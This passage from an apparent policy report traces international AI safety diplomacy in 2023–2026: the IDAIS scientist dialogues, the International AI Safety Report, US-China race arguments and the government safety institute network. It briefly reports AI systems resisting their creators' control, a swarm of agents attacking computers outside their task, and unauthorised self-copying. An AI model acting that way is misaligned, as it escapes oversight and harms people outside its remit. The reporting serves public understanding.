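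Verification research, the main scientific request in the statement, may be easier to separate. It would let a state check a developer's test results, and perhaps later another state's declarations about large training runs. The proposed methods included independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. Researchers from several countries would develop these methods and try to break them. The scientists wanted funding for this and other safety research to grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development.

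In Shanghai the Safe AI Forum worked with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, both Chinese research organisations. The scientists said that some AI systems had already shown the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They called for mandatory safety evaluations and for an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Afterwards they again met Chinese officials and technology executives.

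The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London. Its statement, which Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, reproduced in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), warns that non-state actors with "minimal capacity" will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. It says the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate prevention.

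This brought the shared-risk framing closer to the security framing. The attackers in the statement are terrorist groups, criminals and lone individuals, so two governments that distrust each other could agree to stop them without accusing each other. Loss of control over AI systems, which had been central in Beijing and Shanghai, appears among the "broader set of risks ahead".

The Venice statement had called for international teams, but the London one asks leading countries to develop "domestic capacity" to evaluate models, and to share information about threats. This is mostly coordination, which governments may find easier to accept because neither side has to show the other its models or test methods, but it gives researchers fewer reasons to work together. The statement does ask researchers to publish open-source tools for filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of training data,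 which people in any country could use and improve.

### Writing the International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also wanted a shared account of the evidence. British ministers told Parliament that Bengio would lead a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. This became the *International AI Safety Report*, whose first full edition came out in January 2025 and second in February 2026.

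Unlike the declaration, the report does not need governments' approval, though they advise on its text. For the second edition, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) each nominated a member of an advisory panel. The panel "provided technical feedback only", according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Outside specialists reviewed early drafts, and the panel then reviewed a consolidated draft, along with senior advisers and representatives of industry and civil society. The writers considered the comments but had "full discretion" over the content, and they made no policy recommendations.

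Britain still has a large practical role. Staff of its AI Security Institute and of Mila, an institute in Quebec, run the secretariat, and the British state holds the copyright. Under these rules, a government cannot veto findings it dislikes, but it can decline to support the report, as the United States did in 2026.

Ali (2025) reports in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* that the first edition drew on 100 experts across 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations. The second edition has 32 countries and organisations. The 29 countries among them are the 28 from Bletchley, including China but without the United States, plus Mexico and New Zealand. Bengio confirmed that the American government had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final version. Its reasons are unclear. It may have objected to the content, or the decision may have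 been part of a wider retreat from international agreements, since the United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January.

American researchers stayed involved when their government withdrew. People at Stanford, MIT, Harvard and Princeton helped write the second edition, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the industry reviewers. A change in a government's position therefore need not stop its researchers from taking part. But advising on a report requires no export licence, visa or access to secret models, so this is weak evidence of whether Americans would have continued with a laboratory project.

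The writers were much less geographically varied than the panel. Almost all those with a listed institution worked in North America or Europe. Kwan Yee Ng of the Beijing-based Concordia AI was a rare exception. The senior advisers included scientists from Brazil and Chile, as well as Yao and Zhang from Tsinghua, but none of the industry reviewers was a major Chinese AI developer. Researchers outside the leading Western institutions therefore had more opportunity to comment on the text than to write it.

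The second edition is also narrower, covering only risks emerging at the frontier of AI capabilities. It drops the first edition's treatment of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new UN scientific panel. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that for India and the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness, and that fair access to computing power and data is essential. The narrower scope may make the report more rigorous, but it leaves out some of the subjects on which researchers in poorer countries have most to contribute.

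### Statements and joint work

The published accounts of the five dialogues describe statements, discussions and briefings for officials. They do not mention effects on research, such as experiments that Chinese and Western scientists ran together, money for joint projects, or software that both used. Participants may have arranged some of this privately, and researchers who met at a dialogue would not necessarily mention the meeting in a later paper.

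Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that Fynn Heide, head of the Safe AI Forum, took a delegation to Tsinghua's College of AI in March 2026 for a joint seminar on safety. A seminar is much less than the visiting-researcher programmes that the Beijing statement had requested two years earlier, but it brings scientists together to discuss research instead of the wording of a declaration.

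The clearest joint product is the *International AI Safety Report*. Its contributors had to agree on an account of the evidence, but they reviewed existing research and did no new experiments. Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum, who signed the dialogues' Venice statement, co-wrote the study by Bucknall and colleagues on which areas of safety research rivals could share. Bucknall led a chapter of the second *International AI Safety Report*. The study comes from people who already favoured cooperation, though its analysis may still be correct.

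Progress on funding is less evident. In 2023 and again in March 2024, the scientists asked for a third of research budgets to go to safety. The 2026 London statement asked governments to fund "sustained safety research" but named no share. A researcher could test whether the meetings themselves encouraged collaboration by comparing participants' joint papers before and after the meetings with those of similar scientists who did not attend.

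### Who attends, and whom the talks bind

The signatures suggest a small permanent core with a changing group around it, though critics of such dialogues complain that the same few people attend. Of the 47 people FAR.AI lists, 11 signed all of the first three statements, including the four conveners and the two founders of the Safe AI Forum. Another 27 signed only one. More than half of the 25 signatories in Beijing, and 14 of the 33 in Venice, had not signed before.

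The same core of scientists also holds roles outside the dialogues. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and Russell, Yao and Zhang are among its senior advisers. Bengio also co-chairs the UN scientific panel, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Because these groups overlap, similar conclusions from them are weak evidence that scientists in general agree.

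The geographical gap is wider. Nobody on FAR.AI's list has a stated affiliation in Africa, Latin America or India, though governments from all three attended the Bletchley summit. The organisers wanted to bridge the divide between China and the West, and their guest lists reflect that. Singapore is the main exception, with signatories from its safety institute and its technology regulator.

A more serious objection is that unofficial talks bind no one, not even the participants who sign the statements. The scientists can promise to continue their own research, but they cannot license a chip, open a company's model to inspection or commit a government to a red line. The organisers report that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" for the Beijing statement, which is encouraging but does not commit them to anything.

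The organisers reply that informal agreement can come first and official standards later, as Shaikh hoped at Geneva. The IDAIS statement from Beijing cites the Cold War, when coordination among scientists and governments helped avert nuclear catastrophe. Some of that contact took place at the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons. The comparison supports keeping contact open when governments are hostile. It gives less reason to expect results, because Pugwash scientists could only advise, and arms control still depended on governments that wanted an agreement and had some way to verify it.

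The scientists have become less satisfied with voluntary promises. The London statement asks governments and developers to make testing before release part of "a legal compact". In October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international body to oversee how developers contain models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents (bdnews24, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with both of them, did not sign. He has argued that recent incidents mostly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI. His argument is a reason to doubt the more extreme warnings, but engineers in different countries could still learn from one another's failures.

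## The argument that safety requires a national lead, and its critics

The governments at Bletchley and the scientists at the IDAIS meetings wanted rivals to work together because an AI accident could harm them all. Other writers fear many of the same accidents but conclude that only a country well ahead of its rivals has time to be careful. The policies that accompany this national-lead framing, chiefly chip controls and secrecy, restrict who can do advanced AI research. Chinese commentators have also taken the framing as proof that American concern about safety is a pretext.

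### From powerful AI to chip controls

Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI's Superalignment team, set out the argument in June 2024 in a book-length manuscript, *Situational Awareness*. According to Lawfare, he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people, as soon as 2027. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that AI would surpass humans soon afterwards, and that billions of automated scientists would then do decades of military research in a few years. The first country to have them could overpower all the others.

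Aschenbrenner's example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could be just as decisive. Even nuclear weapons might not protect the loser, because better sensors and swarms of tiny drones could find and disable them.

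Aschenbrenner expects that controlling such systems will be an unsolved technical problem when they arrive, and that developers may need to stop for six months or give much of their computing power to alignment research. He argues that a country two years ahead could do this, but one only two months ahead would "almost certainly race" for fear that its rival would get there first. He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful", since either side could break it and win before the other caught up. He concludes that the United States should stay ahead and use its lead to enforce safety norms on everyone else, as he says it did with nuclear weapons.

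Aschenbrenner worried more about theft than about chips. He thought China could already make chips that were good enough, and that it could easily steal algorithms and model weights unless American laboratories secured them.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has emphasized chips more. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described an "entente" of allied countries that would build AI quickly and deny rivals the chips they needed. Under this plan, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, authoritarian states could share in AI's economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, and would otherwise face a superior military. When the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the performance of American models at lower cost in January 2025, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that its success made chip controls "even more existentially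 important". 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* quoted him as wanting to keep China from taking a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything".

His company has made the same case to politicians. Testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI and that they already have a large advantage in computing power. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, it cites an estimate that Huawei's total computing capacity will be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese models have nonetheless stayed close behind, which Anthropic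 attributes to smuggled chips, data centres abroad, and *distillation* (training one model on another's outputs).

In September 2026 Amodei added a call to slow down. He had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree limits on the pace of progress, and that democracies then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres elsewhere.

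### How decisive a lead would be

The claim that powerful AI is near has divided even people who want America to win. According to Transformer, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". He said this before the acceleration that Amodei describes. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

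This disagreement affects chip policy. Denying a rival chips makes sense if AGI is close and the first country to build it wins. If AGI is not close, a country might do better by selling its technology as widely as possible. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, took the second view and argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips so that China would have less reason to develop its own. He and Amodei both wanted an American lead but disagreed about whether to sell China the chips.

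It is harder to show that AI would give one country a decisive advantage than to show that AI is progressing fast. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Winning wars also takes factories, energy, minerals, logistics and alliances. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all of these irrelevant.

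The Gulf War is a weak comparison for a similar reason. The coalition had already built its precision weapons and trained people to use them, whereas a laboratory with a better model has not yet built any weapons. Aschenbrenner answers that robot factories would close this gap quickly. But Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, finds that armies currently absorb AI slowly because of older software, jamming, limited power on board weapons and difficulty establishing trust. He thinks militaries can solve these engineering and bureaucratic problems, and he wants tougher action against Chinese AI. Still, solving them could take longer than the one to three years in which Aschenbrenner expects the war to be decided.

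### What a lead can buy

The strongest part of the argument, and the easiest to quantify, is that a frightened competitor cuts corners. If a country is *L* months ahead and loses *S* months of progress by slowing down while its rival keeps its usual pace, its lead shrinks to *L* − *S* months. Remler estimates that Chinese systems have been roughly 3 to 12 months behind the American frontier over the past two years. Amodei hopes that slowing down could gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities. On these figures, the United States would lose its whole lead unless China slowed down too.

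According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that the existing lead limits how far democracies can slow down on their own. He therefore combines a slower pace at home with measures to hold China back. A slowdown may also reduce the lead by less than the length of the delay. If Chinese developers depend partly on distilling American models, as Remler and Anthropic say, they would slow down somewhat when American developers did, because they would have no newer model to copy.

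Someone also has to decide to use the lead for safety. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reported that President Trump rejected the proposal within days, saying that America was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge. Leavy (2026) titled his article *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Aschenbrenner treated the lead as time that a careful government could use for safety, but the politicians in charge in 2026 used it as a reason not to slow down. A larger lead might make them more willing to slow down, or no lead might ever seem large enough to them.

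Remler questions the link between a lead and safety on different grounds. An automated Chinese cyberattack, or a freely downloadable model that helps a terrorist group, is dangerous even if American models are better. He therefore considers keeping as large a lead as possible a more useful goal than "winning the AI race", but thinks even that goal partly hides the problem. He would rather governments measure what Chinese systems can do, and notes that many of the most rigorous Western tests leave these systems out. His proposals would bring more Chinese models into safety research, but not more Chinese researchers. He wants Washington to share what it learns with a core group of allies.

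### Whether China is racing

Transformer traces the American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's government announced that it wanted the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The article draws on a forthcoming paper by its author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race towards decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". The evidence is that China's main national strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. Beijing has also made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state programme to build AGI would need. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

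Chinese scholars describe a similar difference. Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, contrasts America's pursuit of "the singularity", the moment when machines surpass human abilities, with China's preference for specialised systems that bring practical returns. But he also wants Beijing to compete, using subsidies and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI.

The same documents can support a more worrying interpretation. Transformer sees caution in China's latest five-year plan, which says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. Remler points out that the plan also lists AI first among frontier technologies, ahead of quantum computing and fusion. Several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. One of them, MiniMax, claims that a model it released in March 2026 handled 30 to 50% of its own development workflow.

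Much of this dispute depends on whether "China" means the government, the army or a handful of companies that compete with one another as well as with Americans. Remler considers the distinction weak, because Chinese law obliges companies and citizens to assist national intelligence work, which makes a company's model available to the state whenever the state wants it. That is a good reason to worry about how Beijing might use advanced AI, but it doesn't show that Beijing is racing to build superintelligence, and the lack of a central programme suggests that so far it isn't. Aschenbrenner's argument requires only that Beijing might start, since he wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese leadership took AGI seriously.

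### A race that people talk themselves into

Some critics worry more about the effects of believing the argument than about its accuracy. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls his story performative, meaning that it helps create the dangerous world it describes. The essay draws on work by Nathan Sears, who found that twentieth-century governments failed to remove threats to humanity because the language of national security prevailed over that of common danger. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, from the same forum, criticises Amodei for ignoring the *security dilemma*, in which one country sees another's defensive measure as aggression and both arm themselves.

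Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University deals more directly with joint research than the other critics do. *Beyond the AI Race* argues that a race makes speed the priority, so companies disclose less and any exchange of safety information becomes politically sensitive. A race also makes accidents more dangerous, because if an AI system malfunctions and damages another country's networks, officials who already expect hostility may mistake the failure for an attack and may have very little time to find out. Xiao thinks sweeping agreements are unrealistic, so she proposes modest steps such as technical exchanges on how to test AI systems, exercises on system failures and a shared vocabulary of risks.

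A game-theoretic model gives some support to the claim that beliefs about the prize matter. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which two players choose whether to race. Their choices depend on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of AI, and whether the prize exists at all. This produces four possible situations:

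| Situation | What the players do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Trust | Both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will cheat |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the one behind sprints to catch up |
| Preemption | Both race |

The newspaper places Amodei's proposal in Subversion, since he assumes that China would keep going while America slowed down. In the model, the player behind stops sprinting when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would do it more harm. Cutting its chip supply does not have this effect. There is least room for agreement when the winner's advantage is greatest, which is how Trump described the race. None of this is evidence about real governments, but it suggests a use for joint safety research that Aschenbrenner overlooks. If Chinese scientists find for themselves that advanced systems escape control, their government has more reason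 to slow down than any American warning could give it.

Defenders reply that strength makes cooperation easier. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which summarises a report on automated AI research, favours a longer American lead because it would provide more time and increase American leverage in negotiations. It also includes work on verification and keeps open the option of international cooperation. This argument is plausible, since arms-control talks often depend on bargaining power. But while leverage may help negotiators, a Chinese researcher deciding whether to join an American colleague's project may see only that the colleague's government wants China to fall behind.

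Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei that chip exports should be controlled but does not think that "an aggressively adversarial framing" leads to good outcomes. If he is right, governments could test the effect of the framing fairly easily by keeping the controls and changing how they talk about them.

The argument also does not show that safety researchers in different countries should work separately. Someone who accepts every step of it has reason to guard chips, model weights and the methods that make models more capable. That reason does not extend to most safety research, such as a method for detecting deception in a model, because America would also be safer if a Chinese laboratory used it, especially if that laboratory might one day get ahead. The exception is safety research that would also make models much more capable.

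### How Beijing hears it

The Global Times, a state-backed Chinese newspaper, responded to Amodei's September essay with an editorial within two days. The newspaper conceded that the essay might look like a rational statement about safety but called it a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). It accused Amodei of wanting to hold back Chinese AI with technological barriers, preserve American dominance and shut China out of global AI governance.

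A later article in the newspaper, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), extended the accusation to Amodei's American opponents. Chinese experts in the article said that both those who wanted to slow AI down and those who refused to were trying to contain China. Poo had made a similar accusation about American research security in 2019, and by 2026 the suspicion had spread to AI safety.

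The foreign ministry responded more mildly than state media, which do not always speak for the government. It called for an "open, inclusive" approach to AI and an end to fear-mongering, according to the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape. CoinGape also reported that Xiao linked Amodei's position to commercial pressure from cheap Chinese models.

The Chinese reading has some basis in the text. Amodei does want China to have fewer chips, and says that pacing should not make the United States lose its lead. But he also asks American companies, including his own, to slow down and let outsiders inspect them, which fits poorly with an aim of containing a competitor. The Global Times editorial was hostile, but it also treated loss of control as a real danger and used it to argue for including China. NDTV quotes its warning that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control" in AI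 development.

Some Americans are equally suspicious of Chinese talk about safety. Remler writes that Beijing uses the term abroad without defining it, while its own AI safety framework lists "challenges to existing social order" among the risks. He calls advocates of cooperation "willfully ignorant" of how the Communist Party uses AI safety as an instrument of state power. He is right that a vaguely defined joint project on "safe" models could improve censorship. A narrower subject would avoid this. The IDAIS scientists, for example, named specific acts, such as AI systems copying themselves without permission.

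### Evidence that the language deters researchers

The most direct evidence is testimony, some of it second-hand. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, just as the White House published its AI Action Plan. Transformer, citing Sacks, reports that an unnamed Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement".

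Both accounts are credible because these people see the Chinese debate firsthand. But the accounts concern the influence of safety advocates, and neither describes a researcher who declined a joint project because of how an American official or company talked about AI.

In a letter to a newspaper, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci cites a study which found that negative descriptions of an adversary make the public more opposed to cooperating against common threats. He acknowledges that the study dealt with the public, not political leaders. It is even weaker evidence about scientists, who often know the foreign colleagues in question. Xie and colleagues surveyed researchers, who more often blamed investigations than official rhetoric for feeling unsafe, but the survey did not ask about AI safety.

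Some people were not deterred. Chinese scientists attended the London dialogue in April 2026, and staff of Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the Singapore Consensus that May, well after the Action Plan. Most were senior or had an employer's support, so they had less to fear than a doctoral student would. Organisers of a safety workshop could test the effect of framing by sending invitations that differed only in whether they gave a shared danger or national leadership as the purpose, assigning them at random, and counting who accepted.

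People who cooperate can face accusations at home. At a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists in 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI regulation. Conservatives criticised him for "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and the head of a lobbying group funded by Meta said lawmakers like him were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. A young American researcher could reasonably conclude that appearing publicly with Chinese colleagues is politically risky.

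Safety groups in China could run a similar risk if they took Western money. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded the think tanks CSET and RAND, which Transformer lists among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China. Under its new name, Coefficient Giving, it also paid for Remler's report and is Transformer's main funder. An official in Beijing could easily portray a local safety group with the same donor as a channel for American influence, even though a donor that supports both sides of the argument is probably not pursuing a hidden plan against China. The group might therefore prefer to refuse the money.

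### "Pacing the Frontier"

Two months before Amodei's essay, "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of his company and its competitors, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. This main request did not mention a national lead. About 1,337 people signed the letter, according to the newsletter of Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They included Amodei, as well as chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

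The letter and the essay share a phrase and a purpose, but they treat other countries differently. The employees asked for an international effort from the start. Amodei begins with American companies and other democracies and turns to China last, listing four levels of possible coordination, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. He says the steps need not happen strictly in order, so the two positions are compatible. Still, a researcher in Beijing could help build the tools described in the letter without accepting that her country should stay behind.

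The letter also has national limits, since the companies Clark names are all Western and the signatories addressed only Washington. IFP, an American think tank, answered the letter with detailed recommendations that developed its international part further. It proposed that the United States use its official AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid progress and prepare ways of verifying them. It also wanted countries with national AI institutes to work together on guidelines and on the technical capacity for verification. A country without such an institute would have no obvious way to join that work.

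## Government safety institutes and who belongs to their network, 2023–2026

The national institutes that IFP hoped would work together on verification date back to the Bletchley summit of November 2023, when Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute. A year later both belonged to a ten-member network that did not include China. Both institutes and the network have since dropped "safety" from their names. The network's membership had not changed by mid-2026, an early sign that the new names may have had little effect on who takes part.

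### How the network got its ten members

The first two institutes, the British and the American, had very different resources. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the British institute's initial budget as £50 million a year, with more than 100 full-time staff. The American institute, inside NIST, had $10 million in March 2024. Both could test important models because developers had offices in their countries, an advantage few other governments had.

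At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to link such institutes in a network. The US Commerce Department held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. By then Germany and Italy were no longer on the list as separate countries, though both belong to the EU, and Kenya had joined. The members' own institutes vary widely in kind and age:

| Member | National body | Founded |
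|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Institute in the science and technology department | November 2023 |
| United States | Institute within NIST | November 2023 |
| Japan | Part of a state technology agency, with about 23 staff | February 2024 |
| Singapore | A university research centre under a new name | May 2024 |
| European Union | The AI Office, a regulator | May 2024 |
| Canada | Institute under the industry ministry | November 2024 |
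| South Korea | Part of an electronics research institute | November 2024 |
| France | A group of existing public bodies | January 2025 |
| Australia | Institute in the industry department | Announced November 2025 |
| Kenya | No details announced | – |

Differences in members' legal powers affect what they can do together. The EU's AI Office can demand documents from developers and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, while Singapore's institute can do neither. A company might be more willing to show an unreleased model to a university centre like Singapore's than to a body that can fine it.

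Signing the Seoul agreement predicts membership of the network better than having an institute does. Nine of the ten members had signed it, whereas France, Australia and Kenya joined before they had an institute, and India, which announced one in January 2025, was still outside the network in 2026. Kenya, the only member that had not signed, had attended the Bletchley summit and is the only African member. All the other national members are rich countries, which is a likely reason for including Kenya.

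China also attended the Seoul summit but was not among the governments that agreed to form the network. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports three explanations that observers discussed in private. Chinese bureaucracy may have been slow to create an institute, the organisers may have wanted only "like-minded" partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and then not being invited. DigiChina concludes that China was left out at least partly because it had no institute. That seems doubtful as a formal reason, because Kenya and Australia joined without one. A preference for like-minded partners fits the membership better, since most members are American allies, but the membership alone cannot show what the organisers intended.

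Some Chinese experts took part in the San Francisco meetings as individuals. They could join some of the discussion but had no formal role in the network's joint work.

### China's counterpart

In July 2024, the prominent Chinese scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who helped convene the IDAIS dialogues, publicly called for a Chinese institute that could join the network, according to ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*. Several groups then competed for the role. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent China's national institute.

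A foreign government looking for a partner in China had to choose among several organisations. Elmgren and Guest (2024), in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, recommended different organisations for different subjects, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory for technical research and a national standards committee for standards. They considered Peng Cheng Lab, which had helped train large Chinese models, less suitable because of its close links to the military.

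The government-backed answer was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which made its public debut in February 2025 beside the AI Action Summit in Paris. It has eight members:

- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry
- the China Center for Information Industry Development, also under that ministry
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
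- Peking University
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- Tsinghua University, whose address and telephone number the association uses
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI)

The association mainly represents China in talks with other institutes, and it also advises the government. When Singer and colleagues studied it in mid-2025, it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* called it a loose network without a secretariat. Singer and colleagues think this design spared the government from choosing among rival institutions, while Geopolitechs suspects it reflects a lack of unified leadership. Both could be true. Either way, a foreign institute that wanted to run an experiment would have to arrange it with one of the eight members.

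Several of these members test models, though some of their criteria would be hard to adopt abroad. CAICT's testing platform covers gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality", the last of which a Chinese state body may define differently from a British one. According to Elmgren and Guest, the platform apparently also checks whether a model makes "appeals for rights" on its own behalf, which may reflect concern about losing control of AI. A joint test for loss of control would probably be easier to design than one for harmful speech.

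The association's name puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security. British ministers distinguished between the two when they renamed their institute that same month, but that distinction is largely lost in Chinese.

In Paris the Chinese association proposed a system with the UN as the central forum, in which national institutes would lead discussion of common risks and share good practice. It also proposed early-warning thresholds for AI that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", exchanges of research and technical tools, and help for developing countries with testing. Singer and colleagues point out that France, a member of the network, and India, which is close to it but not a member, had announced their institutes the month before without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard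 to control. In this respect the Chinese proposal was closer to the original purpose of safety institutes than the French and Indian announcements were.

But the association may have little influence over Chinese developers. In a separate initiative, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had signed safety commitments released by an industry alliance. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the association reissued these in 2025 with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation, and that DeepSeek was absent from the second round.

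The association's dealings with the network depend heavily on which member it approaches. The US government has put BAAI on its Entity List, as it did Huawei in 2019, and American officials worry that technical cooperation would improve systems with military uses. But Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, which means attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses, and the British institute has contacted Chinese organisations. These links show that individual members of the network can work with individual members of the association. A project involving all ten network members would need American consent, and tests for dangerous abilities would be particularly hard to share.

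### The Paris refusal and the new names

At the summit where China presented its association, the network's two founders, the United States and Britain, refused to sign the final statement. The Trump administration had already scrapped plans for staff of the American institute to attend, and Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." The American institute's founding director had resigned shortly after the change of president. The network's funding was also uncertain. Washington had promised it $11 million, but $3.8 million of that was to come through the American foreign aid agency, which the administration had largely dismantled.

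Both governments stayed in the network, so refusing a political statement did not end technical cooperation. But both soon renamed their institutes. Britain's became the AI *Security* Institute in February 2025. The British government promised continuity, but observers took the new name to mean that the institute would leave aside algorithmic bias and freedom of speech. That would matter most to foreign researchers who study discrimination, and much less to those who study cyberattacks or loss of control.

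The United States went further in June 2025, when its AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", yet the new mandate gave national security a central place. The word "safety" appears in none of its six tasks. One task limits national-security testing to a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control, which is harder to demonstrate in advance, does not appear by name.

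The U.S. Department of Commerce also gave the centre new instructions to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help ensure "US dominance of international AI standards". These aims fit poorly with membership of a network that was trying to agree on common methods. A Canadian or Kenyan official could reasonably wonder whether the American delegates wanted to find the best test or to promote the one that suited American companies.

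Much of the centre's practical work continued. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). New agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing in classified settings, with evaluators from across the US government. Secrecy may be necessary when a test involves weapons, but regardless of the centre's name, it excludes nearly all foreign researchers.

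In May 2026 NIST removed "safety" from the name of the consortium of about 280 organisations that had advised the American institute. The consortium's working groups still cover bias, risks and chemical and biological security, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. That autumn CAISI itself became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump ordered agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The order gave the new term the existing legal definition of AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The six tasks listed on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are almost unchanged apart from "SI" in place of "AI".

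CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reported in October 2026 that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science and cyber advisers. If they do, foreign institutes may find it harder to treat the centre as a technical body somewhat removed from politics.

### Testing DeepSeek

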